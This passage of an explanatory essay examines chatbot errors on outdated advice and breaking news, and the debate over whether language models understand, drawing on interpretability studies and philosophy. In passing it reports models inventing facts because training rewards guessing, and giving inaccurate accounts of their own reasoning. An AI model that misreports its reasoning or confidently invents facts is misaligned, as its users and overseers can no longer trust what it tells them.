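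The models followed the advice they were given, whether it was old or new. When the researchers supplied the current advice, the models nearly always answered correctly, including on questions they had got wrong before.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed a model the same document twice and changed only the date on which it was supposed to answer, from one when the advice still applied to one when it no longer did. The two largest models switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. When the document also stated when the advice had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases.

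The dates were less informative than they may sound, because a guideline from 2019 can still be valid in 2026 and nothing in the document shows whether someone has replaced it. A reader has to know about the replacement or look for it. If the document gives an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Publishers could therefore help by marking superseded guidelines with the date they lapsed.

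Preferring newer documents also helps, but less. A search system that took dates into account reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but could favour the outdated document when they were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also found that models sometimes labelled a document as superseded or doubtful and then followed it anyway.

### Chatbots and the day's news

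The largest test of chatbots on current events took place a month after the raid. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February. They based each question on a story published that day by one of six BBC regional services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, so chatbots that search can usually keep up with the news.

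These were multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. They also did much worse on Hindi news, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Most errors came from the search, and a chatbot that found the right page almost always gave the right answer. In 39% of all errors the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it answered from a page about a similar subject with different facts. For example, one chatbot said 10% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a figure from an English-language industry site, when the BBC Hindi article had said 7%.

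The researchers also tried the reverse of the Maduro question by asking about real events with one false detail. Four leading chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. When the questions contained a false detail, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but still chose the right answer only 55% of the time.

Developers have since replaced most of these models. Later reports are smaller and less systematic, but errors about breaking news continued through 2026. Since February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has put claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own findings, and some of the models misidentified footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, Claude did best of the three by keeping to what established news outlets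 had confirmed.

Training a chatbot to avoid both kinds of error is difficult because one that challenges more of its users' premises will catch more false details but also deny more real events that are not in its training data. It can distinguish false details from unfamiliar real events only by searching, so it has to search before it challenges a premise.

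## What the failures show about understanding: the competing views

Some people see errors like these as proof that chatbots understand nothing. Others see them as signs of an unfamiliar kind of understanding, and still others think the errors have little to do with understanding. The dispute is mostly about what chatbots can do. Someone who understands addition, for example, can solve sums they have never seen and can tell when an answer is absurd, and researchers can test a model for both abilities. Most of the arguments below don't depend on whether chatbots are conscious.

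### Prediction without a model of the world

The most sceptical view is that a language model has learnt which words tend to follow which, but nothing about what the words refer to. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots", a name still in use.

In *LLMs are not like you and me*, Marcus uses everyday mistakes to argue for a similar view. Shortly after GPT-5 came out in 2025, he asked it for a list of Canada's prime ministers with photos and dates. The list included Jean Chrétien twice and had William Lyon Mackenzie King dying before he was born. When a reader of his newsletter asked for British prime ministers with an R in their names, GPT-5 left out Winston Churchill.

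All of this is in Wikipedia, so GPT-5 did not lack the information. Even someone who had never heard of King would know that nobody dies before being born. Marcus concludes that the model had no working picture of prime ministers, or of human lives, that could have ruled the answer out. He explains illegal chess moves the same way, since the rules of chess appear many times in the training text.

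Neither example is ideal. The Canadian list was a generated image, so some errors may have come from drawing it. Models process tokens instead of letters, so a question about the letter R partly tests spelling. A mistake shows only that a model failed to use a world model on that occasion, and it may still have one. The Othello models tracked the board and used it to choose moves, which counts against Marcus's claim that language models "never induce proper world models". His weaker claim, that nobody can count on a model to use such knowledge, fits the evidence much better.

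Marcus mentions a report that one company had added ordinary program code to deal with illegal chess moves, and predicts that the code would fail if someone changed the rules. If a chatbot could read the rules of a new chess variant and then play whole games legally without such code, that would be strong evidence against his view.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, even a chatbot that never made a mistake would produce meaningless text, so the eight cases are irrelevant to their argument.

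An experiment discussed in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) bears on whether chatbots have intentions. Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line, and it steered the line towards that word. Beckmann and Butlin think the feature does much of what an intention does, because it comes before the action, guides it and brings about the result. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that planning a rhyme is not the same as intending to mean something.

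### Real mechanisms mixed with shortcuts

The two philosophers who defended the taxi model's internal map had already argued that understanding comes in degrees. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define it as grasping connections and distinguish three levels:

- **Concepts** connect different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge.
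- **The state of the world** consists of facts that a model can connect and, in some cases, keep up to date. In the Othello model, a simple probe could read every square almost perfectly once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.
- **Principles** unify many facts under one rule.

Their clearest example of a principle comes from a tiny model that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. The model first memorized its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it rather suddenly began getting nearly all the unseen sums right.

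The researchers worked out how. The model treats each number as a rotation, so turning by 55 steps and then by 71 goes once round the circle and ends at 13. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k sets how fast the circle turns. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, however, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to be safe. With k = 10, 12 drops to 0.85, but now 24 scores 0.99. The model combines the scores for five different values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

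A memorized table can't supply sums that were never in it, so this model had learnt something more general. It learnt this only when training also penalized large weights, which made it more likely to discard the memorized sums.

Large models are much less tidy, and Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from general rules to memorized snippets, that work on the same problem at once. In studies of logic, researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together perform a calculation) that followed the form of an argument, but circuits that responded to its content could override it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it began "All apples are vegetations" than if it was about fruit. On this account, whether a chatbot answers correctly depends partly on which mechanisms dominate, and a small change in wording can change which ones do.

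Merullo and colleagues (2025) found signs of this mixture throughout a model. They removed the weights that matter for only a few kinds of text and kept those that matter for many. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions from a document. If that holds for other models, errors about obscure facts are weak evidence about how well a model reasons.

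An account based on a motley mix of mechanisms can explain any result after the fact, by attributing right answers to a real mechanism and wrong ones to a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz accept that good answers alone can't show which was at work, so their account makes predictions only where someone has already found the mechanism. It would count against their account if researchers switched off a supposed mechanism of understanding and the answers hardly changed, or if they traced how a model produced its best answers to new problems and found only memorized fragments. The most complete traces so far come from tiny models with a single task.

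### One model, many characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The model continues a conversation the way a suitable character from its training text would, but no single character is fixed at the start. Many fit the first few lines, and each new line rules some out.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the player asks yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was. If the player then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. The rhyming experiment suggests that chatbots do sometimes settle on a word early, since Claude had apparently chosen "rabbit" several words in advance.

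Shanahan and colleagues also explain outdated answers as role play. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion. In their view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the period of its training text, who would have named France, rather than stating a literal belief of its own.

They add that regenerating a false answer can show what kind of falsehood it is. An invented fact should vary between attempts, while a false fact stored in the weights should stay the same. The study of outdated facts partly supports this, because some of the outdated answers showed less uncertainty than the typical correct one.

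David Manheim applies the idea to knowledge in a forum post, *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*. He thinks language models do contain models of the world, but as "a bunch of fragments". People have fragments too. A physics student uses one set of equations for a falling object and another for heat, and part of understanding physics is knowing which to use. Manheim argues that a chatbot switches according to the wording of the conversation, and may have no clear boundary between real physics and the physics of a bludger, an enchanted ball in the Harry Potter books. A commenter objected that in Manheim's example, GPT-3.5 made clear that bludgers belong to the Harry Potter universe.

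The idea that models play characters can't explain all the failures. The taxi models learnt from lists of moves, with no speakers to imitate, and still implied an impossible map. The reversal curse appeared when researchers swapped the two halves of a fact. Shanahan and colleagues also limited their argument to models without post-training, and warned that the distinction between the performer and its characters might not hold after post-training.

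Later research suggests that post-training does give one character a special place. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a scale from the ordinary assistant to fantastical characters. Researchers could use this scale to test the role-play explanation by asking a question in many wordings and recording the model's position on the scale each time. If the model contradicted itself while staying firmly at the assistant's end, a change of character would be a poor explanation for the contradiction.

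### Who holds the belief?

A chatbot that gives opposite answers in two conversations has contradicted itself only if the same believer gave both. The believer might be the model, the hardware, the conversation or the character the model plays.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes a chatbot's "quasi-beliefs" to the conversation. A system has quasi-beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. As Beckmann and Butlin summarize his argument, the model is a poor candidate for having them because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one chip may serve many users at once, and successive replies to one user may come from New York, Texas and California. The thread of the conversation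 lasts from one reply to the next. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and persists even though no single computer holds it.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give a similar answer for a different reason. In a comment on an essay by pauldfr, Goldstein argues that a system has beliefs if they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour, just as geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because they are part of the best explanation of the geological data. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs that fits everything a model says across its conversations, because each conversation is roughly its own agent.

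Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and in his view this is too little to sustain a mind. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the characters against his argument.

Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that much more carries over. As a model writes, it stores the results of its earlier processing and draws on them for each new token. By their count, the 101st token in Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 connections to these stored results (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens), and each connection carries 128 numbers. The plan to end on "rabbit" carries over this way. If the service switched to a different model halfway through the line, the new model would receive the words without the plan and might end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin would therefore count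 two minds in that conversation, where Chalmers counts one.

This reply is weaker than the numbers make it seem. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually recomputes the stored results from the transcript, with only tiny differences. Nearly everything in those results therefore follows from the transcript and the weights, the two things Birch had already allowed for.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider the character a serious candidate. They cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that an internal direction for true and false depends on the character the model is playing. A probe that appears to measure what a model believes may therefore be measuring what its current character would accept.

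In Smolin and Wilder's repeated-reasoning experiment, answers that followed one line of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually not as well as they predicted answers from the same line. What looks like belief seems to depend partly on the model and partly on the conversation.

Some of the failures look less serious if each conversation is a separate believer. The 14 inconsistent stock forecasts would then come from 14 believers, none of which contradicted itself. But this doesn't make Bing's placement of February 2023 before December 2022 look any better, because that happened in a single reply.

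### Missing clocks, tools and rewards

A more practical explanation is that chatbots lack things people take for granted. A person in a room without a calendar would also lose track of the date, and a student who gets no credit for a blank answer will guess, but neither shows a lack of understanding.

Much of the evidence fits this well. Grok had no access to X's reasons for suspending it, and the Replit agent apparently couldn't read the manual. One of Manheim's commenters makes the same argument about invented facts, attributing them to training that rewards a model for "giving it a shot" over admitting ignorance. Manheim agreed that his own theory doesn't explain everything.

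Whether "belief" is the right word may also depend on a chatbot's equipment. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that it is useless to ask a simple text chatbot whether a pot is full of water, because it can't look. A chatbot with a camera, web access and the ability to run programs can change its behaviour in response to what it finds out. Shanahan thinks each addition lessens the need for caution about the word "belief".

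But equipment helps only if the model uses it well. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its prompt and still treated 2025 as fictional. Perplexity had a search engine, but its software flagged the question about Maduro as likely fraud. Some models labelled a document out of date and followed it anyway. Knowing when to check something, and what to do with the result, is arguably part of understanding, so missing equipment and missing understanding are not sharply distinct.

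This explanation would be wrong if models made the same errors just as often after being given a clock and a search tool and penalized for wrong answers. So far, such changes have often reduced errors substantially but not eliminated them.

### People make up reasons too

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper on self-explanation gives a reason not to infer too much from a bad account of one's own reasoning. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

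Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a plausible cause for their choice rather than observing the actual one. Their evidence was that outsiders who knew only the situation tended to give the same explanations as the people in it. Researchers now use much the same comparison to test whether a language model has privileged access to its own workings. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would fail that test, but so would the shoppers' explanations, and nobody takes that as evidence that the shoppers didn't understand stockings.

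People's beliefs are also less coherent than Manheim's comparison with chatbots implies. Smolin and Wilder point out that people are imperfect at turning vague beliefs into exact numbers, and that how they are asked can affect the numbers they give. So incoherent forecasts alone don't show that a model has no beliefs.

The comparison with people rebuts a bad argument against understanding, but it doesn't show that models understand. Models also fail where people rarely do. Almost anyone who knew that Daphne Barrington directed a film, for example, could name its director. Beckmann and Queloz see a further difference in how people can handle their shortcuts. People can notice a conflict, override a hasty answer and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. A model that regularly did this without prompting would weaken the contrast.

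### New theorems and old mistakes

A general lack of ability can't explain the errors either. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

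In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. As Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

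Marcus's essay, written before these proofs, approvingly quotes a lawyer who called language models "an echo of recorded memories". An echo can't contain a construction that nobody had thought of, so the proofs are strong evidence against the parrot view, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence against Marcus's complaint about reliability, because a system can fail many times before it produces a correct proof.

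The proofs also limit what role-play can explain. A model may be playing a brilliant mathematician, but to play one who proves an open conjecture, it has to produce a proof. At that point there is little practical difference between acting the part and having the ability.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This helps to explain how the same technology can prove theorems and still disappoint in everyday research. It fits the eight cases less well, because many of those errors were easy to check. A calendar would have shown the year, and a news site would have shown whether US forces had captured Maduro, but the chatbots replied without such checks. If these errors remained common after developers had added reliable checks, a lack of tools would no longer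 fully explain them.
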